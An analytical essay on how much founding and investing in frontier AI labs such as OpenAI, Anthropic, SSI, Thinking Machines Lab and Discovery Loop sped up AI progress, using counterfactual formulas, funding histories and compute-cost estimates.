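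OpenAI made the bet instead. In May 2020 it announced GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. GPT-2 had 1.5 billion. The largest comparable model from anyone else, Microsoft's Turing-NLG, had 17 billion.

Brin was speaking with years of hindsight, but Gwern Branwen, an outsider, had reached much the same view in 2020. In *The Scaling Hypothesis*, he asked why no other lab had built GPT-3. The hypothesis is that simple neural networks keep getting more capable, and eventually become generally intelligent, as people train larger ones on more data. Branwen thought few researchers outside OpenAI believed it.

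OpenAI's rivals could have afforded to train GPT-3. Gwern put the cost at around $5 million, and the training took about twice as much computation as AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's program for playing Go. He wrote that the rivals lacked "the courage of their convictions". In his account, Google Brain was too practical to spend that much on a speculative idea, while DeepMind expected to build intelligence piece by piece, finding the right algorithm for each ability, and saw no need to hurry. OpenAI could never have beaten DeepMind at DeepMind's own approach, so it had little to lose by trying another.

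Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's first researchers, had left for Tesla by then, and even he described the GPT-3 paper as the moment he realised that the field had changed. In a passage Willison quotes, he said that in about 2011 he would hardly have known what to do with a computer ten times bigger, but that after GPT-3 he knew exactly what to do with one.

Gwern judged the labs from their papers and researchers' tweets, so he could easily have missed work in progress. He noted that by 26 October 2020, 152 days after GPT-3, nobody had announced a comparable model with more than 17 billion parameters. (He left out designs like Google's GShard, which use only part of the model at a time.) But DeepMind later disclosed that it had trained Gopher, with 280 billion parameters, that November and December, so it must already have been preparing a model larger than GPT-3 when Gwern wrote this.

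The whole field took about two years to adopt scaling, so people who expected a rush were also wrong. *Are we in an AI overhang*, a 2020 LessWrong post, predicted that within months GPT-3 would prompt companies like Google and Facebook to start projects a hundred times larger. DeepMind's Gopher was 1.6 times the size of GPT-3. In May 2022, Gwern wrote in *Scaling hypothesis revisited* that several organisations had built their own equivalents of GPT-3 and that DeepMind and Google Brain were both giving priority to scale.

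### How much later would it have come?

Rivals took those two years to copy OpenAI, and they would probably have taken longer to make the discovery unaided. Gwern quotes the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who wrote after the first atomic bombs that a scientist who knows a problem has an answer is already about halfway to finding it.

The growth of other companies' models before GPT-3 gives a rough estimate of the delay. Nvidia announced a model with 8.3 billion parameters in August 2019, and Microsoft announced Turing-NLG, about twice the size, six months later. If the largest models outside OpenAI had kept doubling every six months, one would have matched GPT-3 in about October 2021, 17 months after GPT-3 came out. But two models are weak evidence of a trend. Both also came after GPT-2, so OpenAI had probably already influenced them, and growth might have stalled once training became so expensive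 that only someone who believed in larger models would fund it.

In one online discussion, a critic of OpenAI guessed that ChatGPT's abilities would have arrived three to seven years later without the company's bet on scaling, but admitted to eyeballing the figure. In October 2025, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, suggested a much shorter delay. According to NDTV's *We were working on chatbot too*, he said Google's own chatbot hadn't yet been good enough to release, but that Google would probably have launched it a few months after ChatGPT.

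These figures don't conflict, because Pichai was imagining a world in which OpenAI didn't launch ChatGPT but Google had already seen GPT-3 and spent two years catching up. A few months may be about right for the effect of the launch, but it can't be the effect of founding OpenAI, because without OpenAI Google would have had no GPT-3 to learn from.

Any estimate of the founding's effect also depends on where OpenAI's researchers would have gone otherwise. Sutskever would probably have stayed at Google, and Dario Amodei had worked there too. With Google's chips, they might have trained something like GPT-3 sooner than the trend suggests, or they might have spent years failing to persuade their managers to approve it. My estimate is speculative, but a delay of one to three years seems most plausible.

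A two-year delay to GPT-3 would have delayed AGI by less than two years. Chips would have been cheaper by the time somebody tried, and DeepMind, with Google's money, could have scaled up faster than OpenAI did. For example, if GPT-3 had come two years late and the labs had then taken seven years to reach AGI instead of eight, AGI would have come one year later. The labs probably wouldn't have made up all the lost time, because OpenAI's success also brought in the money for new data centres, and those would have started late too. Some people argued in 2020 that a later start followed by faster progress would have been worse, since the world would have had less time between seeing what AGI might look like and getting it.

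The founding formula also covers the case where an existing lab would have done the work later, because R includes the work that rivals drop when the newcomer does it first. Suppose other labs' 2019 plans would have produced a model like GPT-3 four years after OpenAI did, but without OpenAI they would have changed those plans and built one only two years after. Then L is four years, R is minus two, and OpenAI brought the model forward by two years. Any extra work that GPT-3 inspired at other labs would raise R.

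### Where Amazon's billions would have gone

A new lab can also take the place of another new lab. People argued about this in September 2023, when Amazon said it would invest up to $4 billion in Anthropic, starting with $1.25 billion. Colvin and Robison (2023) wrote in *Amazon’s big bet on Anthropic looks even more important* that Amazon's cloud division was "scrambling to stay relevant" after ChatGPT. Amazon was the last of the three big cloud companies without a large stake in a model developer, according to the AI Now Institute's *Amazon's partnership with Anthropic shows size matters in the AI industry*, and had until then offered its customers models from many developers.

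In *Amazon to invest up to USD4 billion in Anthropic*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, one participant took the deal as further evidence that creating Anthropic had been bad for the world, because Amazon would push for profit at the expense of safety. Another disagreed, arguing that without Anthropic, Amazon would have put its billions into a company that didn't care about alignment, the work of making AI systems do what people intend. In this person's view, Anthropic was in effect imposing a tax of very roughly 50% on commercial interest in AI and spending it on alignment.

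A third participant thought that without Anthropic there would probably have been no independent lab "remotely competitive with OpenAI" for Amazon to invest in, because Anthropic's founders had been largely responsible for OpenAI's success with the GPT models. Someone asked what would have stopped another company from hiring people away from the top labs. Someone else named xAI and Inflection as alternatives, but suspected that they had started only because Anthropic had intensified the race. The reply was that they would have started anyway once ChatGPT came out.

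Inflection started before ChatGPT, so it didn't need ChatGPT as a trigger, and Musk had his own reasons to found xAI. But if rumours about Claude hurried ChatGPT's release, Anthropic had some influence on the boom that paid for both companies. In that case, it would be wrong to count them as substitutes that would have appeared in exactly the same form without Anthropic.

One participant noticed that they were comparing different scenarios. If Anthropic had existed but turned Amazon down, it would still have been a strong lab with other interested investors. Google agreed to invest up to $2 billion in it a month after Amazon's deal. If Anthropic had never existed, its founders would probably have been at OpenAI, and Amazon would have had to choose among weaker companies such as Cohere and Inflection or spend more on its own models. Amazon later hired Adept's leaders and invested in OpenAI,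 which suggests that it would have spent most of the money on AI anyway.

The same money might have bought less progress elsewhere. Suppose Amazon would have spent 80% of the $4 billion on AI anyway, but each dollar would have bought half as much progress as it did at Anthropic. That spending would have achieved 40% as much, so Anthropic's existence added as much progress as $2.4 billion spent at Anthropic. Both sides of the exchange would then be partly right, because most of the money would have gone to AI anyway, but nowhere else would have used it as well.

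The 50% tax is hard to believe, because a frontier lab spends so much on chips to train models and serve customers. A much lower rate could still matter, since 5% of $4 billion is $200 million, more than six times Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI. But the $200 million counts as a gain only if the alternative company would have spent less on safety, and if Amazon lets Anthropic keep spending it. Jai Vipra, a former research fellow at the AI Now Institute, expected Anthropic to struggle to avoid Amazon's influence.

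The person who proposed the tax also conceded that the case would be worse, potentially far worse, if effective altruists had supplied all of Anthropic's money, because one would then have to compare that investment with the best charitable use of the money. This bears on Anthropic's first round because Tallinn and Moskovitz could have given their money directly to safety research, which nobody expected Amazon to do.

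A likely substitute changes the founding formula as follows:

effect = q × f × [(L + R) − p × (L′ + R′)]

Here p is the chance that another new lab would have taken this one's place and reached the frontier, and L′ and R′ are the substitute's own progress and its rivals' response. In the earlier invented example, L + R was six months and q was 5%. With an even chance of a substitute that would have moved the frontier by four months, the net figure falls from six months to four, and when f is 1 the founding money's effect falls from about nine days to six. It would fall to 26 minutes, the effect of the ordinary later investment, only if substitutes could be expected to reproduce 99.8% of the lab's effect on the frontier.

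### Was OpenAI better than the alternative?

If another lab would probably have taken the new lab's place, it matters how that lab would have behaved. Karnofsky said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that OpenAI cared more about AI's risks than the company that would otherwise have existed. Whether he was right depends on which company he had in mind.

Without OpenAI, the most likely candidate to build GPT-3 was part of Google, and it isn't obvious that Google would have been less careful. DeepMind's founders were worrying about the dangers of AI before OpenAI existed, and Google kept its chatbots private until ChatGPT put pressure on it to release them. In an interview transcribed in Versolexis' *The hardest problem AI ever solved*, Hassabis said that ideally the best scientists would have worked on AGI together, understanding each step before taking the next, even if it took a decade or two longer.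 But he was describing an ideal, and Google's shareholders might not have waited that long. He also said other leading labs had been "playing around" with the same technology before OpenAI scaled it up and released it.

The critic who guessed at three to seven years partly agreed with Karnofsky's defence, ranking OpenAI at perhaps the 90th percentile of the companies that might have existed in its place, but didn't think this made up for the lost years. Karnofsky's argument is strongest when the substitute would have arrived at about the same time. If nobody else would have built GPT-3 for another three years, OpenAI was not taking the place of a worse company during that time.

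By 2025, Karnofsky was working at Anthropic and making a broader version of the argument. In 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, he considered what would happen if everyone who shared his fears stayed away from AI companies. He expected only "a slight slowing down", because others would "snap up all the investment and capital and a lot of the talent", and he thought the result would be worse overall. He acknowledged that his job and his marriage mean he isn't neutral.

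His forecast is plausible for 2025, when several rich companies were racing and most of their leaders didn't want to stop. It is much less plausible for 2015 or 2020, when, if Gwern was right, few people were willing to bet on scale and many of them worked at OpenAI. How easily others can replace a lab, like an investor, depends on when it starts.

### Do rivals copy a careful lab?

A careful lab might do good by improving how its rivals behave, even if nobody would have taken its place. Karnofsky suggested that such a lab could make safety measures so cheap that competitors adopt them. It could also attract staff by being responsible, which would push others to compete on responsibility, or study its own powerful models and publish what it finds.

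His model for the first of these is a campaign for cage-free eggs. Open Philanthropy funded activists who asked grocers and restaurant chains for pledges, and companies agreed because the change was cheap and the protests were embarrassing. He thought companies had kept perhaps half of the pledges, or more. The comparison supports the case for Anthropic less than he suggests, because campaigners applied the pressure without anyone founding a new egg company. However, somebody had to work out a standard that companies could afford, and a lab with its own frontier models is well placed to do that for AI.

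Rivals have adopted some of what Anthropic did first. In September 2023 Anthropic published a policy requiring stronger safeguards for models with more dangerous abilities. OpenAI published a similar framework that December, and Google DeepMind did so the following May. In May 2025 Anthropic released a model with extra protections against helping people make biological weapons, and OpenAI did the same in July. But OpenAI had been warning since February that its models were close to being able to give such help, so Anthropic's release may not have affected its timing. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, had also promoted such policies and might have persuaded the other labs without Anthropic's example.

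Competition has weakened these commitments as well. In April 2025 OpenAI said it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Anthropic is no longer bound by the first version of its policy. In the race model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, rivals slow down for a cautious newcomer only if they expect its caution to last, and they have less reason to expect that from a lab that loosens its rules.

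Anthropic's defenders also credit it with Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations a model with strong hacking skills so that they could secure their software before others had such a tool. This was careful, but the model wouldn't have existed in that form without Anthropic. How much credit Anthropic deserves therefore depends on how soon another lab would have built an equally dangerous model and whether that lab would have been as careful.

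In January 2026 Hassabis, who competes with Anthropic, told Axios that commercial pressure was "actually driving the right type of behavior", because business customers want guarantees about safety, security and the handling of their data (*DeepMind CEO "surprised" OpenAI moved so fast on ads*, 2026). In June he was worried about a "race to the bottom" among the top labs and called for regulation, according to Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026). These views are consistent, because a bank will pay for a model that doesn't leak its records but has little reason to pay extra for a lower risk of a catastrophe that would fall on everyone. If Anthropic didn't exist, banks would still want the guarantees Hassabis described from Google and OpenAI, though having a rival supplier makes it easier for them to insist.

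There is decent evidence that rivals copy precautions that take little effort, but very little that any of them has slowed down because a careful lab joined the race. Copied precautions make AI less dangerous without changing when it arrives, so they don't appear in L or R. Suppose, for example, that an extra lab raises the chance of catastrophe from 20% to 22% by adding competition. Its precautions then have to cut the risk across the whole industry by about 9% to undo the harm. If they spread only to labs that account for half of the risk, they have to cut the risk from those labs by about 18%. If an equally fast but careless lab would have entered instead, the extra two percentage points of risk would have come anyway, and any precaution that the careful lab added would be a gain.

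## Does the distinction hold when investors compete to fund new labs?

Since ChatGPT's release, well-known researchers have raised a billion dollars or more without a product, so a new lab's first investors may now be as easy to replace as its later ones. The cost of competing has also risen so much since then that a later round can decide whether a lab remains a competitor.

### First rounds since 2023

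| Lab | Date | First outside round | Valuation | Lead investors | Frontier model by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| xAI | December 2023 | $134 million of a planned $1 billion | Not public | Not public | Yes |
| Safe Superintelligence (SSI) | September 2024 | $1 billion | $5 billion | No lead named; Andreessen Horowitz and Sequoia took part | None released |
| Thinking Machines Lab | July 2025 | $2 billion | $12 billion | Andreessen Horowitz | No, by its own account |
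| Emulate | September 2026 | Up to $700 million, still in talks | Not public | Index and Lightspeed, if the deal closes | Too new to judge |
| Discovery Loop | December 2026 | $1.2 billion | Not public | Radical Ventures and Khosla Ventures | Too new to judge |

xAI hardly needed outside money to start. According to Fox Business' *Elon Musk's xAI gets $6B in new funding and announces valuation*, it launched its Grok chatbot in November 2023, a month before it told regulators that it had sold about $134 million in shares. Musk was rich enough to pay for the lab himself, so no outside investor could have prevented it by refusing. In May 2024 xAI raised another $6 billion, which took its valuation to $24 billion.

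Ilya Sutskever's SSI got part of its first billion dollars from an insider. Verdict's *OpenAI co-founder’s new venture raises $1bn to develop safe AI* (2024) lists among the investors a partnership that SSI's chief executive, Daniel Gross, ran with Nat Friedman. Outsiders were also keen to invest, and five months later SSI was negotiating a round at a valuation of more than $30 billion, six times its first, though it still had no revenue (Nolan, *OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever’s new AI startup*, 2025).

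Only xAI has clearly trained a frontier model. *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) covered its Grok 4.5 alongside OpenAI's GPT-5.6. SSI had not unveiled a product by late August 2026, according to *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (Globes, 2026). Outsiders can't check whether SSI's unpublished work is further along.

Thinking Machines Lab released its first model in July 2026. The lab's *Inkling* (2026) describes the model as "not the strongest overall model available today, open or closed". The model came within three points of GPT-5.6 on a leaderboard where people compare web apps built by models, but it was 72 points behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.

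### Can founders now replace their first investors?

Mira Murati, OpenAI's former technology chief, seems to have had more offers than she needed for Thinking Machines Lab. Fortune (2025) cited a report that she had doubled the amount she was seeking to $2 billion, and three months later she had raised that amount. By contrast, according to one account, Anthropic's founders cut the target for their first round from $500 million to $100 million.

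Founders also give up less of their companies. Investors bought about a sixth of Thinking Machines for $2 billion, since the $10 billion valuation in Bloomberg's *Murati’s Thinking Machines Raises Cash at $10 Billion Valuation* (2025) excludes the new investment. Founders Fund bought nearly half of DeepMind with its first payment.

Investors have also become more willing to back competitors. Anjney Midha recalled that some venture capitalists turned Anthropic down because they already had money in OpenAI. Andreessen Horowitz has since invested in xAI, SSI and Thinking Machines Lab. Lightspeed has invested in SSI and Discovery Loop, and was also negotiating to lead Emulate's round with Index, according to *Former DeepMind world-model researchers’ startup Emulate in talks to raise $700M* (Dina, 2026). (Emulate builds world models, which generate simulated environments.) A founder whose preferred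 investor declines can therefore still approach firms that have backed rivals.

None of this covers researchers without a reputation. The founders in the table had worked on prominent projects at OpenAI or Google, apart from Musk, who had his own money. Founders who asked for a billion dollars and got nothing rarely announce it, so the table can't show how many there were. A researcher with a strange idea and no famous results may still be in Hassabis's position in 2010, and one willing investor could decide whether their lab exists.

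Even some of the famous founders might have failed to raise money in a quieter market, because investors can back companies they would otherwise refuse when venture capital is plentiful. But investors who fear AI now supply only a small share of the money available. If they had all refused to invest in 2021, Anthropic might have started later or been smaller. In 2026, the same refusal would probably not stop a well-known researcher from starting a lab.

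### The rising cost of staying at the frontier

In 2024 the research group Epoch AI estimated that the cost of the most expensive training runs had grown about 2.4-fold a year since 2016. If costs have kept growing at that rate from the roughly $5 million spent on GPT-3, a frontier training run cost about $400 million in mid-2025 and $950 million a year later.

Thinking Machines Lab's $2 billion would then have paid for five frontier runs when the lab raised it and two a year later, and would pay for less than one in mid-2027. The money would run out sooner than that, because a lab also has to pay for salaries, failed experiments and the chips that serve its customers.

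The lab seems to have spent much less than that on Inkling. As a rule of thumb, training takes six arithmetic operations per active parameter per token, which is a word or piece of a word. Inkling uses 41 billion parameters at a time, and the lab trained it on 45 trillion tokens, counting images, audio and video as well as text. That makes about 1.1 × 10²⁵ operations, 35 times as many as GPT-3 needed but only about half of what outsiders estimate for GPT-4, which OpenAI finished training in 2022. Training methods have improved since then, so each operation achieves more, and the figure leaves out later stages of training. Still, the lab does not seem to have been training at the scale of the leaders yet.

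The leading labs now plan on a different scale. In November 2026, Fortune reported that Anthropic had disclosed in a securities filing about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure. That is more than 7,000 times the company's Series A. Anthropic took in $17 billion in the third quarter. At that rate, the commitments equal about 13 years of revenue, so the company must be counting on a great deal of growth.

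For a lab of that size, one more investor makes little difference. According to *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation* (Deutscher, 2026), OpenAI's latest round was $11 billion, less than 1% of its valuation. Anthropic went public in November, in what Parekh (2026), in *AI*, called the biggest initial public offering ever. Public shareholders are about as replaceable as investors can be, because anyone with a brokerage account can take their place.

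With $17 billion of quarterly revenue, Anthropic can also pay for a lot of training without raising money from investors. But its spending commitments create a risk that a smaller lab doesn't have. If sales fell while the bills were still due, Anthropic might need a large sum quickly, and an investor who supplied it could again decide whether the lab survives.

### Three labs that left the race in 2024

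Three well-funded start-ups stopped trying to build frontier models in 2024, when large companies hired their leaders and many of their staff.

Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, started Inflection with others in 2022. In June 2023 it raised $1.3 billion from backers that included Microsoft and Nvidia. It planned a cluster of 22,000 of Nvidia's best chips. In March 2024 it released a model that it said came close to GPT-4. Less than two weeks later, Suleyman and most of the staff left for Microsoft, which reportedly paid Inflection about $650 million, mostly to license its models. The remaining company turned to selling AI to businesses.

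Adept raised $350 million in 2023 to build AI agents that operate ordinary software. In June 2024, Amazon hired its chief executive and much of its team. Adept said that keeping to its original plan would have meant devoting significant attention to raising money to train its own large models.

Character.AI's founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, returned to Google that August with some of their researchers, in a deal reportedly worth $2.7 billion. Character.AI kept its chatbot service but said it would rely more on models from other developers.

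Adept is the clearest evidence that cost drove start-ups out, because the company gave fundraising as a reason. Inflection's case is less clear, since it had raised one of the largest rounds of its time only nine months earlier. Its chatbot earned little, and its leaders may have doubted that more money would fix that. Character.AI's founders may have just accepted an attractive offer. But Microsoft, Amazon and Google could all offer researchers enormous computing power immediately, which a venture capitalist could not.

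Inflection's backers helped create a competitor that lasted only about two years. Most of its staff then joined Microsoft, so the lab's lasting effect depends on whether they got more done there than they would have if nobody had brought them together. Character.AI's backers paid for a new lab, but they eventually also helped strengthen Google, where Shazeer became one of the leaders of the Gemini project.

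### When a later payment matters more than the first

Thinking Machines Lab may now be approaching a similar decision. In September 2026, The Information's *Thinking Machines Lab In Talks to Raise Billions* reported that the lab was seeking at least $1 billion at a valuation of about $40 billion. The Information later changed the sum to $5–6 billion. *Nvidia would fund half of Thinking Machines Lab's raise* (Dina, 2026) noted that the details came from Andreessen Horowitz, which had been briefing its own investors. As an early shareholder, the firm had reason to make the lab sound sought after.

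Стаценко (2026) reports in *Стартап бывшего техдиректора OpenAI Миры Мурати готовится привлечь $5 млрд* that by November the lab was still preparing the round and a third of its team had left, some for Meta. The departures make the money more urgent, because researchers are less likely to stay at a lab that can't train competitive models.

The difference between $1 billion and $6 billion matters a great deal here. Nvidia announced a partnership under which Thinking Machines Lab would use at least one gigawatt of its newest systems, with the first due in early 2027. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said in 2025 that a gigawatt data centre costs $50–60 billion. A lab would normally rent one, and if the rent spread that cost over five years, it would be at least $10 billion a year. At that rate, even $6 billion would last at most about seven months.

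SSI's early money was also not enough for what it wants to do. By July 2026 it had raised more than $7 billion, according to SiliconANGLE's *Ilya Sutskever’s Safe Superintelligence gets access to Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform* (2026). That month NVIDIA (2026) announced that it had invested in the lab and would help increase its computing power about tenfold. Sutskever said that SSI has "research that is worthy of scaling up" and that a big Nvidia computer would let it do so. He was promoting a partnership, but a lab that has spent two years on small experiments probably needs a large computer to find out whether its ideas work.

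Another investor with the same cash might not have fully replaced Nvidia, since chips are scarce and Nvidia decides who gets its newest ones. But Alphabet, which designs its own AI chips, already owned shares in SSI, so SSI had at least one other possible supplier.

Whether a payment like this is decisive depends on three sums. M is what the lab could raise in time without the investor, m is what the investor pays, and T is the threshold, the amount the lab needs in order to compete. The payment carries the lab over the threshold if:

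M < T ≤ M + m

If M is already as large as T, the lab would have competed without the investor's money. If M + m is still below T, the investor has paid for a lab that falls behind.

In an invented example, Thinking Machines Lab needs $5 billion to train a frontier model. Without Nvidia, it could raise between $1 billion and $6 billion, with every amount equally likely. If Nvidia invests $2.5 billion, there is a 50% chance that its money is decisive, because other investors must provide at least $2.5 billion but less than $5 billion. Suppose also that another frontier lab would move the frontier by only a month, because the industry is much larger than it was. Nvidia's expected effect is then about 15 days. If the industry spends $1 trillion a year, the formula for scaling capital would put the effect of the same investment at 22 hours at most.

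By comparison, an investor might put $100 million into the first round of a famous researcher's new lab. If there is a 1% chance that the lab wouldn't start without this investor and a 10% chance that it reaches the frontier, where it would also be worth a month, the expected effect is about 43 minutes. Nvidia's later payment has about 20 times as much effect per dollar.

Different invented numbers could reverse that result. If the new lab's founder were unknown and had no other offer, the 1% would rise to nearly 100%, and the first payment would have the larger effect per dollar. A payment's date is therefore a poor guide to its importance. It matters more whether the lab lacked another source of money in time and whether the payment carried it over the threshold for competing. Both may have been true of Microsoft's first $1 billion for OpenAI in 2019, although OpenAI was more than three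 years old.

### Questions for classifying a payment

An investor, or someone judging one afterwards, can get most of the way with five questions:

1. Who else had offered money or would probably have done so, and how soon?
2. How much would the lab have had without this payment?
3. How much did it need to open, and how much to compete at the frontier?
4. Did the investor bring anything besides cash that others couldn't, such as chips, a respected name or unusually patient terms?
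5. If the lab had failed to start or dropped out, where would its staff and its other investors' money have gone?

Discovery Loop's first round is a recent test case. Jeff Dean, formerly Google's chief scientist, started the lab in August 2026 with Sanjay Ghemawat, Oriol Vinyals and Quoc Le to build AI that solves problems in machine learning, science and engineering. On 2 December, Dean (2026) announced in *Our Seed Round* that the lab had raised $1.2 billion.

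Other money was almost certainly available. Dean called the round oversubscribed, meaning that investors wanted to put in more than the company would take. Founders often say this, and he gave no figure for the excess, but four other firms and more than 200 individuals joined the two lead investors. If investors offered $200 million more than the company took, anyone who put in less than that could have dropped out without changing the total.

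The lab, which has 43 people, could also have opened with much less money. If it needed $300 million for its first two years, it could still have started without the investors behind up to $900 million of the round. Nobody has published how much each investor paid, but it is very unlikely that any one of them supplied more than $900 million, which is three quarters of the total.

The $1.2 billion is unlikely to let the lab compete at the frontier for long. It would pay for roughly one frontier training run at 2026 prices, assuming costs have grown at the rate Epoch AI estimated. Dean wrote that the lab already runs experiments on a scale comparable with much larger organisations, and that its staff are, by various metrics, at least ten times as productive as people elsewhere. If that is even partly true, the lab may need less money than its rivals, but a start-up's own measurements three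 months after launch are weak evidence.

Some of the investors were famous, including Geoffrey Hinton, who shared a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks and has warned that people could lose control of AI. The lab could surely have replaced his money, since all 200 individual investors would have supplied only a twelfth of the round even if each had put in $500,000. His name is harder to replace, and it may reassure researchers who share his fears. But Dean wrote that thousands of people applied within 24 hours of the launch, well before he announced the investors, so the lab doesn't seem to have needed famous investors to attract applicants.

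Without Discovery Loop, its founders would probably have stayed at Google, where Dean and Vinyals had helped lead the Gemini project. Google therefore lost some of what the new lab gained, although its parent company, Alphabet, bought a share of the lab. Much of the investors' money might have gone to other AI companies instead, since several of the firms in the round back more than one.

By these answers, the round was founding capital, but probably no single investor's contribution was decisive. The lab could still have a large effect if its agents speed up AI research. They have already run more than 5,000 automated attempts to improve the lab's models and systems. Anyone asked to fund a later round would have to answer the questions again. By then the founders may have impressive results and a dozen willing investors, or they may need several billion dollars for one large training run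 and have only one company willing to provide the chips.
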